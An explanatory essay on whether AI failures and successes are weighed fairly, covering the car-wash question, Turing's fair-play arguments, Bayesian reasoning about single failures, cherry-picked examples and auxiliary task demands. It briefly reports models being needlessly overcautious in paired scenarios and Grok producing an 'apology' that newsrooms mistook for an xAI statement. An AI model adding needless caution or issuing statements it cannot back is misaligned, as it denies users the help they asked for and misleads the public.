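# Are AI systems judged by a double standard when their failures are set against their successes?

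## What is a double standard in judging machines?

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) partly by its successes and partly by its mistakes, which often suggest opposite conclusions. Most AI systems in the news are learned systems, programs whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text and which power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Nobody can tell what such a system can do by reading its code, so researchers test it, often on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers), and report its error rate, the share of tasks it gets wrong. Critics tend to take the wrong answers as a sign that the successes did not show real ability, and defenders reply that people make mistakes too.

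In February 2026 an argument of this kind spread across social media. The original post asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the post recommended walking, which would leave the dirty car at home. The mistake was striking because LLMs were by then very good at much harder tasks. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this failure with the models' proficiency at complex mathematics and programming.

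Felix Wunderlich works with Opper, a company that routes requests to many different models, and put the question to 53 of them. On a single try 42 answered "walk". The most common objection, Wunderlich (2026) reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, was that humans would fail this too. So Opper had Rapidata, a firm that collects human judgements, ask 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% chose driving. The objectors had a point, then, since more than a quarter of the people got it wrong, but only seven of the 53 models beat the human figure over ten tries each. (The failure is also a dated one. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, answered "drive" on the single run in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*.)

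A double standard is different treatment of two candidates that isn't justified by any difference relevant to the question. Different treatment is often reasonable. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about an electronic computer he was designing, the mathematician Alan Turing compared the machine with a human computer, a person who did calculations for a living. Such a person, he observed in the text printed in *The Essential Turing* (2004), can usually tell by common sense roughly how accurate an answer is. The machine had no common sense, so Turing wanted mathematicians to prove limits on its errors. It was fair to require this only of the machine, because the question was how far to trust the figures and the person had a safeguard that the machine lacked.

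In *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, Miessler (2025) attacks the complaint that an LLM may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Miessler replies that if one security expert assessed the same target ten times over a few months, those assessments would vary a lot too. If the complaint is that variation by itself makes an adviser worthless, this is a good reply, and whoever complains should either dismiss the expert as well or drop the charge. But the reply is irrelevant if the complaint comes from an engineer who wants to replace an ordinary program with the LLM, because the engineer is comparing the LLM with a program that gave the same output every time.

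### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the disagreement over the car wash comes from confusing three things that "LLMs can reason about everyday tasks" might mean. It might be a claim about capability, that a system can do some kind of task. It might be a claim about likeness, that the system does the task the way people do. Or it might be a claim about reliability, that the system succeeds often enough to depend on in the conditions where someone intends to use it. A single failure affects each claim differently.

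*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition, on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *Just aware enough* (2026) gives the same definition but adds that conditions must be appropriate. The word "reliably" is there to exclude flukes. A capability claim concerns only good conditions, so a system can have the capability and still be unreliable in ordinary use.

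On this definition, one wrong answer is weak evidence that a capability is missing. GLM-4.7 got the car wash question wrong on Wunderlich's single run, then right on six of ten further runs. Even twenty failures in a row can be inconclusive. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times on the bare question and got no correct answers, but the score rose to 85% when the prompt made the model set out the situation and the task before answering.

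Jo's 85% does not settle the question in the model's favour either. Li and colleagues point out that a model will answer "drive" if it recognises that the car has to be there, but also if it has merely learned that driving is the safe choice. Asking about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish the two, because "drive" is no longer the right answer. One prompt they tested raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden requirement. On a separate set of paired questions, the same prompt did not help the model distinguish cases with a requirement from cases without one.

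When the question is instead whether machines resemble people, a single failure can be quite informative if people never fail that way, but somebody has to find out what people actually do. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of near-identical scenarios in which a small edit, such as swapping a couch for a lamp, removes a hidden requirement. Human raters chose the more demanding option in 96.5% of ratings where the requirement held and in 9.8% where it did not. The ten models they tested chose it needlessly in 12% to 39% of trials. This is some evidence that the models differ from people in kind, because they are overcautious where people are not. However, the human figures look better than they should because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the test scenarios.

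Correct answers are also poor evidence of likeness between machines and people. Perplexity's model Sonar answered "drive" on Wunderlich's single run, but the reasoning it gave was that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and food production pollutes. In ten more runs it gave the same reasoning and concluded "walk" every time. Mistakes that people also make support a claim of likeness only if people make them for the same reason. Rapidata's respondents pressed one of two buttons, so we don't know whether the 28.5% who chose walking were misled by the short distance or weren't reading carefully.

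A model's reliability depends on how often it fails, so a single failure counts only as part of that rate. Eleven of the 53 models were right on Wunderlich's single run, but only five were right on all ten of the later ones. Even ten correct answers in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because a model that errs one time in ten will still produce them about 35% of the time. A brilliant success does little to offset a poor rate. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the case of a model that solves a hard mathematics problem once and then fails it five times after a slight change in temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. A user who has to depend on that model will care more about the five failures than the one success.

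"People do that too" can be a strong reply to a complaint about reliability if it comes with a rate and refers to the people who would otherwise do the job. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that whether a system counts as "human-level" depends on the benchmark and the sample of humans chosen. The car wash figures measure two different things. GPT-5 wavered between the two answers and was right seven times out of ten, while 71.5% is the share of people who were right when asked once. Most people might be right every time and the rest wrong every time, so the figures don't by themselves support Wunderlich's remark that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average human.

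The same confusion appears in arguments with more at stake. Early in 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. In a reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro grant that LLMs have produced correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, but deny that this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across a very wide range of situations. They count robustness and reliability as part of what "general intelligence" means, and say their opponents rely mostly on performance across tests. On that account, much of the disagreement is about which claim is being made, whether or not either side has changed the definition to suit itself. What Marcus calls "ridiculous AI fails" are relevant to whether a system is robust, but much less relevant to whether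 a particular proof is correct.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance from competence, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky in 1965. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without being competent, while one who knows the material but panics is competent and performs badly.

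Two responses to the car wash question roughly match the two students. Sonar's argument about calories received credit it did not deserve. In one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, its written reasoning mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the wash, but it still answered "walk". Researchers use the term "auxiliary factors" for things outside the ability being tested that can spoil performance in this way. When they do, the failure is a bad guide to what the system knows.

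Wu and colleagues tried to measure how often that happens. They wrote 1,145 questions with an impossible premise buried among distracting numbers. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues then questioned models again without the misleading framing, found that they often had the relevant common sense, and concluded that the fault lay in elicitation, not competence. This conclusion seems somewhat too broad. The re-questioning covered cases in which a model had already noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, where one would most expect it to have the knowledge. It is less clear whether models that computed an answer with no sign of noticing the problem had the knowledge too.

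Millière and Rathkopf also come close to formally charging researchers with a double standard. Experimental psychologists apply the distinction to people in both directions, asking whether a success was lucky and whether a failure was misleading. Millière and Rathkopf write that researchers studying LLMs almost always apply it in only one direction, doubting the successes and taking the failures at face value. They say this asymmetry suggests bias unless it is justified.

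Half of this double standard is probably justified. Developers sometimes train models on benchmark questions or close imitations of them, as Marcus and his co-authors complain, and this is a good reason to be more suspicious of a model's high score than of a human stranger's. It doesn't justify taking a model's low score at face value. The habit of taking failures at face value may also be weakening, since Wu and colleagues asked in 2026 whether a failure was misleading.

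### Two opposite mistakes

Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases in judging machines. Anthropomorphic bias is crediting a machine with human abilities without enough evidence. Anthropocentric bias is denying a machine an ability because it falls short of, or differs from, an unjustified human standard.

A clear case of reporters judging a machine more leniently than a person occurred in January 2026, when users were generating sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Several large news outlets reported that Grok had apologised or that xAI was repairing its safeguards. As Ball (2026) explains in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, xAI had announced nothing of the kind. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", the news agency Reuters took the output for a statement, and other newsrooms copied it. Grok had no means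 of investigating what had gone wrong, so its output was not news. Reporters would hardly have printed an account of a company's internal failings from a person who had no access to the company.

To illustrate the opposite mistake, Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition different from the one people use. Someone who concludes that the model cannot really add is treating the human method as a requirement for addition, when the test should be whether the model's method works on new sums. They agree that a model that had only memorised a giant table of sums would not be competent, because it would fail this test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this bias to "anthropodenial", a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, and includes under it the practice of holding models to standards that humans would not meet either.

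An ordinary remark about the car wash can reflect either bias. "People do that too" is anthropomorphic if the speaker assumes that a shared error must have a shared cause. "No person would ever say that" is anthropocentric if the speaker treats the strangeness of an error as proof that the ability is missing. Either remark may also be a fair reply, depending on the claim.

### Turing on fair play

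The charge that machines are treated unfairly is almost as old as the electronic computer. In his 1947 lecture, Turing considered an argument from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine that tries must sometimes fail to answer. According to the argument, a human mathematician would look for new methods and eventually find the answer.

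Turing argued that "fair play must be given to the machine". A machine could be allowed to give occasional wrong answers instead of sometimes giving no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when trying out new techniques, and "it is easy for us to regard these blunders as not counting" and let them try again, but we would probably not do the same for a machine. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorems limit how much intelligence a machine can show only if it must never be wrong. Turing also asked for fairness in preparation. Mathematicians train for a long time and individually add little to the body of knowledge, and he saw no reason to expect more of a machine.

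Turing was defending a claim about what machines could do, not excusing their errors in general. In the same lecture, he was strict about when to rely on their output. Besides the proved limits on error, he wanted programs to check their own results frequently and halt when a check failed.

Turing returned to the subject in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he proposed the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing admitted that the game might be too hard on the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because slowness and mistakes in arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would infer that he could not think. A machine might likewise do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a man does.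 Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play well. The test is therefore meant to give evidence of intelligence if a machine passes, but to show rather little if it fails.

Turing also considered the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes, which sounds odd now. In 1950 the worry was that an interrogator would identify the machine by its accuracy at arithmetic. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game would make errors on purpose. In the sample dialogue near the start of the paper, the witness is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for half a minute and gives 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. His more serious reply was that he thought the complaint confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from how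 it was designed. An error of conclusion is a false statement from a machine that is working properly. He wrote that a machine that draws general conclusions from examples must be expected to get wrong results now and then. Learned systems draw on examples in this way, and "walk to the car wash" is an error of conclusion because no part of the hardware had broken.

Turing also thought that humans give wrong answers too often themselves to be entitled to much pleasure when a machine makes a mistake, and that the "petty triumph" is only over the one machine that failed. Another machine may get the same question right. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on all ten runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, was right on all ten.

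## How much can one failure show?

Turing's point was that a blunder counts only against the machine that made it. How much a failure proves also depends on how the claim is worded. One wrong answer disproves "This system always multiplies correctly." It doesn't disprove "This system can multiply," because people who can multiply also make mistakes. It barely weakens "This system usually multiplies correctly," since a system that got 950 of 1,000 answers right and then misses one more has only gone from 95% to 94.9%.

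Jo's car wash prompts showed that a model can fail a whole run of attempts at a task and still be able to do it, and *Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar case in multiplication. An LLM got two of three products wrong without help, giving 299 × 89 as 26,911, and got all three right once the prompt contained a worked example of the method.

Likewise, one correct answer refutes the claim that a system never succeeds at a task, but it barely changes how likely it is that the system usually succeeds. Most of these arguments are about claims between "always" and "never", such as "it has learned to multiply". A single failure may be very weak or strong evidence against such a claim, depending on which question the system got wrong.

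### A hundred right and one wrong

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman imagines a machine that is said to have learned to multiply, though some people suspect that it has only memorised pairs of questions and answers. It gets 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then completely fails on 213 × 261. Ullman thinks it would be a mistake to report 99% success, because the failure suggests that the machine has no general method, which should also work for larger numbers.

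The average is misleading because it gives every question the same weight. It also depends on which questions the tester chooses. Someone who asked the same machine for one small product and 100 large ones might report a score of 1%.

Still, people who know long multiplication sometimes get 213 × 261 wrong, so the failure can't be conclusive. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives a way to work out how strong it is. Begin with the rival hypotheses and how likely each one seems before the test. For each hypothesis, ask how probable the observed result would be if that hypothesis were true, and multiply the two numbers. Then divide by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. For two hypotheses G and M and some evidence E, this is

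P(G given E) = P(G) × P(E if G) ÷ [P(G) × P(E if G) + P(M) × P(E if M)]

Let G be the hypothesis that the machine has a general procedure for multiplying, and M the hypothesis that it has a memorised table of small products. Ullman gives no probabilities, so we have to assume some. Suppose G and M are equally likely at the start. Suppose also that under G, the machine misses one small product in 1,000 and one large product in 20. It then gets all 100 small products right with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905. Under M, suppose it never misses a small product but has to guess at large ones, and guesses right one time in 100.

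| Result | Probability if G | Probability if M | Belief in G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | | | 50% |
| 100 small products right | 0.905 | 1 | 47.5% |
| 213 × 261 wrong | 0.05 | 0.99 | about 4% |
| A fresh large product right | 0.95 | 0.01 | about 81% |

The 100 successes lower the probability of G only slightly, to 47.5%, because a table is marginally better than a general procedure at small products. The one failure then lowers it to about 4%, so Ullman is right that the failure matters far more than its share of the average. But if the same machine later gets a different large product right that it can't have seen before, the probability of G rises to about 81%.

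Large products are diagnostic items here, meaning that their outcomes are much more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. This is true whether the machine passes or fails, though with these numbers a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A failure on a large product is about 20 times more likely if the machine has a table, while a success is 95 times more likely if it has a procedure. Ullman recommends in his abstract that outlying failures should outweigh average success rates. That's good advice when the average comes from easy items, but it would be bad advice if it led someone to discount a success on a hard one.

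### How far the numbers can be trusted

Someone might object that even a machine with a sound procedure would often get a large product wrong, because the calculation has many steps. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) describes a simple model in which each step goes wrong independently with probability p, so the chance of getting N steps right is (1 − p)^N. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products plus some carrying and adding, so say 20 steps. If one step in 100 goes wrong, the machine will get about 18% of such products wrong, well above the 5% assumed in the table.

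This makes less difference than one might expect. A machine that made an error on one step in 100 would have only a 37% chance of getting 100 small products in a row right. Putting both figures into Bayes' rule leaves G at about 6%. So the easy successes are useful, because they limit how error-prone the procedure can be.

The objection is stronger if the machine finds carrying much harder than single-digit products, because the easy items don't test carrying. If a machine with a general procedure would miss half of all large products, G falls only to 31%. That error rate is plausible for LLMs. Balter and colleagues tested models from several companies and found that accuracy fell sharply as the number of digits to process grew, often to nearly zero where that number was highest.

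A more serious problem is that G and M might both be false. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems to answer immediately, without a calculator. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers right. The imagined table would have given far fewer right answers, and the imagined procedure far more. The model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, it still gave an odd digit for an odd one or an even digit for an even one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance.

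Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model keeps track of whether a digit is odd or even more robustly than of which digit it is. If so, it is computing something, but what it computes isn't ordinary multiplication. Bayes' rule only divides belief among the hypotheses that somebody has thought to list, so "4% for G" shouldn't be read as "96% for a memorised table" unless there really are only two possibilities. (The models in this experiment were small. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models are better at arithmetic, and often use a tool for larger calculations.)

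The last row of the table also depends on the word "fresh". Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) explain why in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, where Ullman returns to multiplication. They imagine a model that is only a lookup table. Whenever it fails, it adds the question and the correct answer to the table. It never fails the same question twice and its scores keep rising, but it still only looks things up. They call this "training away" a test, and warn that it can happen to commercial models whose developers keep updating them with questions that users have sent. If the machine later succeeds on 213 × 261 itself, after critics have made that question famous, the success is about as likely with a lookup table as with a procedure, so G stays at about 4%.

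Some successes plainly can't come from a table of stored answers. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports on networks that could use an external memory and learned addition from step-by-step demonstrations with five-digit numbers. They then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. The demonstrations spelled out the procedure, so the networks didn't discover it, but they must have been carrying it out.

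### Failures and successes picked for show

All of this assumes that the tester chose 213 × 261 in advance and would have reported the result either way. Many of the failures that people post online don't meet those conditions. Suppose that a critic tries 1,000 items on a system that fails on 1% of them. The critic will typically find about ten failures, and the chance of finding none is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004.

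Now suppose that the critic publishes the most embarrassing of the ten without saying how many items it took to find. The critic was practically certain to find a failure to publish whether the system failed rarely or half the time, so seeing one gives a reader almost no reason to think that the system is the worse one. If the critic had instead picked one item beforehand and reported the result, a failure would have been 50 times more likely from the worse system.

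The number of attempts matters less if an able system would hardly ever make the mistake. If such a system would make it once in a million tries, a critic with 1,000 tries would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it, so the failure is still strong evidence that the system isn't able. A defender who objects that the critic went looking for failures therefore also needs a rough estimate of how often an able system would fail on similar items.

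Selection can affect whole test sets as well as single examples. Some researchers build tests by asking people to write questions until they find ones that a particular model gets wrong, and then keep only those. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that this method can give a score of zero to any model that ever makes a mistake, and that similar models will also do very badly, whatever their ability. In many language tasks the accepted answer is just the majority's judgment, and even a careful human annotator will sometimes disagree with it, so a test made up only of those disagreements would give the annotator a zero too. Bowman found several papers that used results from tests built to include only a model's errors as evidence of what models can't do, without mentioning how the questions had been chosen.

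Ullman's paper is open to the same complaint. Besides the multiplication example, it reports failures by GPT-3.5 on stories about what people believe, and Ullman acknowledges that the paper doesn't describe every case tried. Future models might train on a systematic set of variations, which is a good reason not to publish one, but without it readers can't tell how often the model failed.

Researchers can make a reported failure more informative by checking whether it depends on details of the test. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports failures by a network that has to learn made-up words for colours and rules. Brenden Lake suggested checking whether the failures were a quirk of the order in which the network saw its study examples. The researchers shuffled the order, ran the test again and printed the counts for both versions, so readers can see how much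 the order mattered. One output appeared 1,993 times with the original order and 2,785 times with the shuffled one.

People who select successes deserve the same suspicion. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so its developer will nearly always have a success to show. Even the machine with the memorised table, which guesses one large product in 100 correctly, has a 63% chance of at least one correct guess in 100 products. If its developer shows only that answer, G rises from 4% to about 7%, rather than to 81%.

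Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, relies on a demonstration of this kind in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). Noam Chomsky's sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is famously grammatical but meaningless. Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for ten more like it and got "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly" and nine others, which he takes as a sign that the model can generalise about syntax. He acknowledges that some of the sentences aren't really meaningless, but he doesn't say how many times he tried. The example shows that ChatGPT can do this at least once, but it provides very little evidence of how often it would succeed.

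Some successes show that a system has an ability, however many attempts they took. Bolton and colleagues mention that LLMs have resolved some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open conjectures. A system with no mathematical ability wouldn't hit on a correct proof in a million attempts. The number of attempts is still relevant to what the system costs to use and how often it will help.

### Which teaches more, a success or a failure?

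Researchers who study language learning disagree about this question. Many linguists, following Chomsky, think that children hear too little language to learn its grammar unless they are born with some knowledge of it. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) propose testing such claims on artificial neural networks, which include LLMs. Researchers would train a network without something that learners supposedly need and see whether it still learns the grammar.

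One of Warstadt and Bowman's examples concerns sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives". A researcher could remove every sentence of this kind from the training text and then check whether the network still prefers "lives" to "live" at the end. If it does, learners can master this bit of grammar without ever meeting such a sentence. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because the network has no eyes or ears and nobody to talk to, and a child who had all those things might have succeeded. They conclude that successes are "more meaningful than negative results".

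A network's success is evidence about children only if the network had no important advantage over a child. GPT-3 learned from about 200 billion words, whereas a ten-year-old has encountered perhaps 100 million, so GPT-3's good grammar is weak evidence about what children need. Warstadt and Bowman also accept that a failure would be strong evidence if the network had every advantage that a child has. They favour successes because, in practice, it's easier to build a network that is worse off than a child than one that is at least as well off in every way. Piantadosi cites them for a looser version of the argument, that the successes of these models are likely to be more informative than their "inevitable limitations" because the technology is young.

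Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply to Piantadosi and take the opposite view. Under the heading "Failures are More Informative than Successes", they argue that a success proves nothing if the system could have reached it by a shortcut. They find such a shortcut in BLiMP, a widely used grammar test that Warstadt and Bowman helped to write. Some of its questions are meant to check whether a model can match a verb to a subject some distance away. In two-thirds of these, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun. A model that followed the rule "agree with the leftmost noun" would get full marks without using any information about sentence structure.

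Kodner and colleagues also give examples from outside grammar. Networks that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs were responding to rulers and ink marks that doctors had left in the pictures. On a multiple-choice test about images, where guessing would have given 25%, models scored 65.7%, but they still scored 52.9% when they saw only the answer options, without the image or the question.

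The calculation for the multiplying machine helps show what each side gets right. A success is strong evidence that a system has an ability if systems without it would almost never succeed, and a failure is strong evidence that it lacks the ability if systems with it would almost never fail. Warstadt and Bowman are considering experiments where a network might fail for many reasons even though the grammar is learnable, so a failure is weak evidence. They also assume that a network wouldn't succeed unless it had learned the grammar, which Kodner and colleagues deny. If a shortcut gives full marks, a model that uses it is as likely to succeed as one that knows the grammar, so by Bayes' rule a success shouldn't change our view of which kind of model we have.

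But that doesn't make failures more informative. If the leftmost-noun rule and real knowledge of grammar both get every question right, a wrong answer doesn't help us choose between them either. Failures are more informative than successes only if the shortcut sometimes gives wrong answers. Suppose the shortcut is right on 90% of items and real knowledge is right on 99.9%. Then a success is only about 1.1 times as likely from a model with the knowledge as from one with the shortcut, while a failure is 100 times as likely from the model with the shortcut. The heading is true of tests like this, but not in general.

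We would learn more from a better test item than from either rule of thumb. In "According to the senators, my niece has left", the shortcut of matching the verb to the leftmost noun, "senators", would give "have". A model that knows the grammar should nearly always choose "has", and a model using the shortcut should nearly always choose "have", so either answer would be evidence of which one the model is using.

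Kodner and colleagues also say it's reasonable to conclude that LLMs are probably "cheating" on these tests until someone proves otherwise. This seems too strong. When a test can't distinguish a shortcut from real knowledge, passing it isn't evidence of either. Someone who thinks cheating is likely needs another reason, such as the skin-cancer case and others like it. Kodner and colleagues do have some reasons of that kind, and they acknowledge that the existence of a shortcut doesn't show that a model used it.

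People sometimes even treat a success as evidence that language models don't learn as people do. Linguists have invented "impossible languages", with rules that no human language is supposed to have. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models don't learn like people because they learn some of these languages about as easily as real ones. The argument depends on people finding such languages much harder to learn. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) denies this, citing a 2003 experiment whose subjects learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. If that result holds up, the models' success is about as likely whether or not they learn like people, so it doesn't show that they learn differently. The 2026 paper recommends using the whole pattern of successes and failures to work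 out how the models learn, which is more sensible than treating one result as decisive.

### One model or all of them?

Kodner and colleagues say, and the other side agrees, that a failure counts against the particular network that failed, in the conditions in which it learned, but doesn't show that neural networks as a class can't succeed. Successes do have a logical advantage here, because a single success refutes the claim that no system of this kind can do a task, whereas the next system might easily do what one system failed to do.

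*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to multiply from examples, some showing the full working and others only the answer. When only a tenth or a quarter of the examples showed the working, the models got almost nothing right after the first stage of training. After a second stage, which rewarded correct answers, they got 100%. Someone who had tested them between the two stages might have concluded that this kind of network can't multiply.

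Even the way a model fails may not carry over to other models. When Qwen3.5-2B got a digit wrong, it had a very strong tendency to replace an odd digit with another odd one and an even digit with another even one. In the models from Meta and Google that Bolton and colleagues tested, this pattern was no more common than expected by chance.

Researchers also tend to keep citing failures after better systems have replaced the ones that failed. Bowman's main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who found that small automatic additions to a reading test could fool the best systems of the day. On one version of the altered test, the best system they studied scored 39 out of 100. A 2019 system scored 69, which cuts the error in half, yet researchers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current" systems. Bowman also looked at ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a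 2021 conference, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. Anyone who relied on that literature would have been comparing new models' successes with the failures of older models.

Bowman therefore proposes a rule for reporting failures. The writer should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it. There is no matching rule for successes, and Bowman says this is deliberate. Developers will check that a new model can still do what the old one did, but nobody routinely checks whether it still fails where the old one failed. The difference in treatment isn't a double standard, though it looks like one, because a reported failure is more likely than a reported success to be out of date.

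Failures can support a conclusion about a whole class of systems if they persist across many different members of it. Kodner and colleagues think the English past tense is such a case. Children often apply the regular pattern to irregular verbs, as in "feeled", and very rarely apply an irregular pattern to regular verbs, as in "wang" for "winged". Neural networks of the 1980s didn't reproduce this pattern of errors, and according to Kodner and colleagues, much more powerful ones still don't. They infer that the fault probably lies in neural networks generally, though they allow that some future design might fix it. Forty years of similar failures are much better evidence for this than one failure would be, but they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures, because the networks share much of their design and may be failing for the same reason. The failures are also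 evidence about whether networks learn as children do, and a network can get its past tenses right without learning that way.

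## Can a system have an ability and still fail the test for it?

Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, although they can't yet talk. They would all score zero on a vocabulary test that required speech, but psychologists wouldn't conclude that they understood no words. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses this example to argue for interpreting language models' failures with the same care.

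According to Millière and Rathkopf, in a March 2026 paper in *Computational Linguistics*, researchers who test LLMs worry far more about lucky successes than about misleading failures. They call the resulting mistake "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a system that fails a test of a competence always lacks it. They suspect the mistake comes from a reasonable wish to restrain people who credit machines with too much.

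Their account also limits what can serve as an excuse. An auxiliary factor has to lower performance and be independent of the ability being tested. A chemistry student can blame a low mark on nerves, which have nothing to do with chemistry, but not on being unable to balance equations, which is part of chemistry. It is usually easy to show that a factor lowers performance, but much harder to agree that it is independent of the ability.

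### Three kinds of obstacle

Some tests require abilities beyond the one they are meant to measure. Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models in two ways on pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one version, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical and told it to reply 1 or 2. In the other, they checked whether the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability, which can be calculated because an LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word.

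Models generally scored better when Hu and Frank read off their probabilities than when the models had to give a verdict. Models from two of the five families did hardly better than guessing when giving verdicts. The gap between the two methods also tended to be wider in smaller models, so a test that requires verdicts can make a small model look further behind in grammar than it is. Hu and Frank found the same pattern in word prediction and in one of their two reasoning tasks. They also tested one model at ten points in its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier, so when an ability seems to appear depends partly on the test.

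Hu and Frank argue that removing extra demands from a test doesn't make it more lenient. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems makes it measure something besides arithmetic. Reading off probabilities still leaves some doubt, because many of their sentence pairs came from BLiMP, the grammar test in which Kodner and colleagues found a shortcut. Whether a demand is extra also depends on the purpose of the test. Giving verdicts on sentences is an extra demand if the question is whether a model has learned English grammar, but not if someone wants a proofreader, because proofreading consists of giving such verdicts.

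A second kind of obstacle is a limit on how much computation a system can do before it answers. People face this limit when they get a sum wrong in their heads and then get it right with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can process its input repeatedly before producing a word. The model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in mason jars who needed larger jars "because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks" after more rounds, though it had learned nothing in between. The model's scores on whole reasoning benchmarks also rose with extra rounds, which is stronger evidence than a single sentence with two possible answers, where the change could be luck.

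Most current systems get their extra computation by writing. Developers train reasoning models, a kind of LLM, to produce a long stretch of working before they answer, and the same model can go from failure to success on a problem if it may write more. (Critics blamed a cap on output for some of the failures that Apple researchers reported on logic puzzles in 2025.)

The third obstacle is interference between things a network has learned. Millière and Rathkopf's example is a small network learning to add as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Such a network first memorises the sums in its training set and later forms a general method. Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inner workings of one and found that, even after the general method had formed, the memorised answers kept interfering with its results on new sums until further training removed them. A real network can therefore have both a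 procedure and a memorised table, unlike the multiplying machine in Ullman's story, which had one or the other. When a network has both, a wrong answer may come from the table.

Nobody could have discovered this from the network's answers alone. Millière and Rathkopf think that looking inside a model is the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. But they warn that a structure found inside a network may contribute little to what the network does, so researchers who find a general method there also have to show that it affects the answers.

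### Popcorn in a transparent bag

The best-known argument over a failed test concerns theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one kind of story, a container is mislabeled, and the child has to work out what a newcomer will think is inside. A child who answers with the actual contents gets it wrong.

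Early in 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories like these to several LLMs and concluded, as Ullman reports, that the best of them did about as well as nine-year-olds. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for the version Kosinski published in 2024, so that the models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4, a stronger model, solved 75% of them, roughly the level of a six-year-old.

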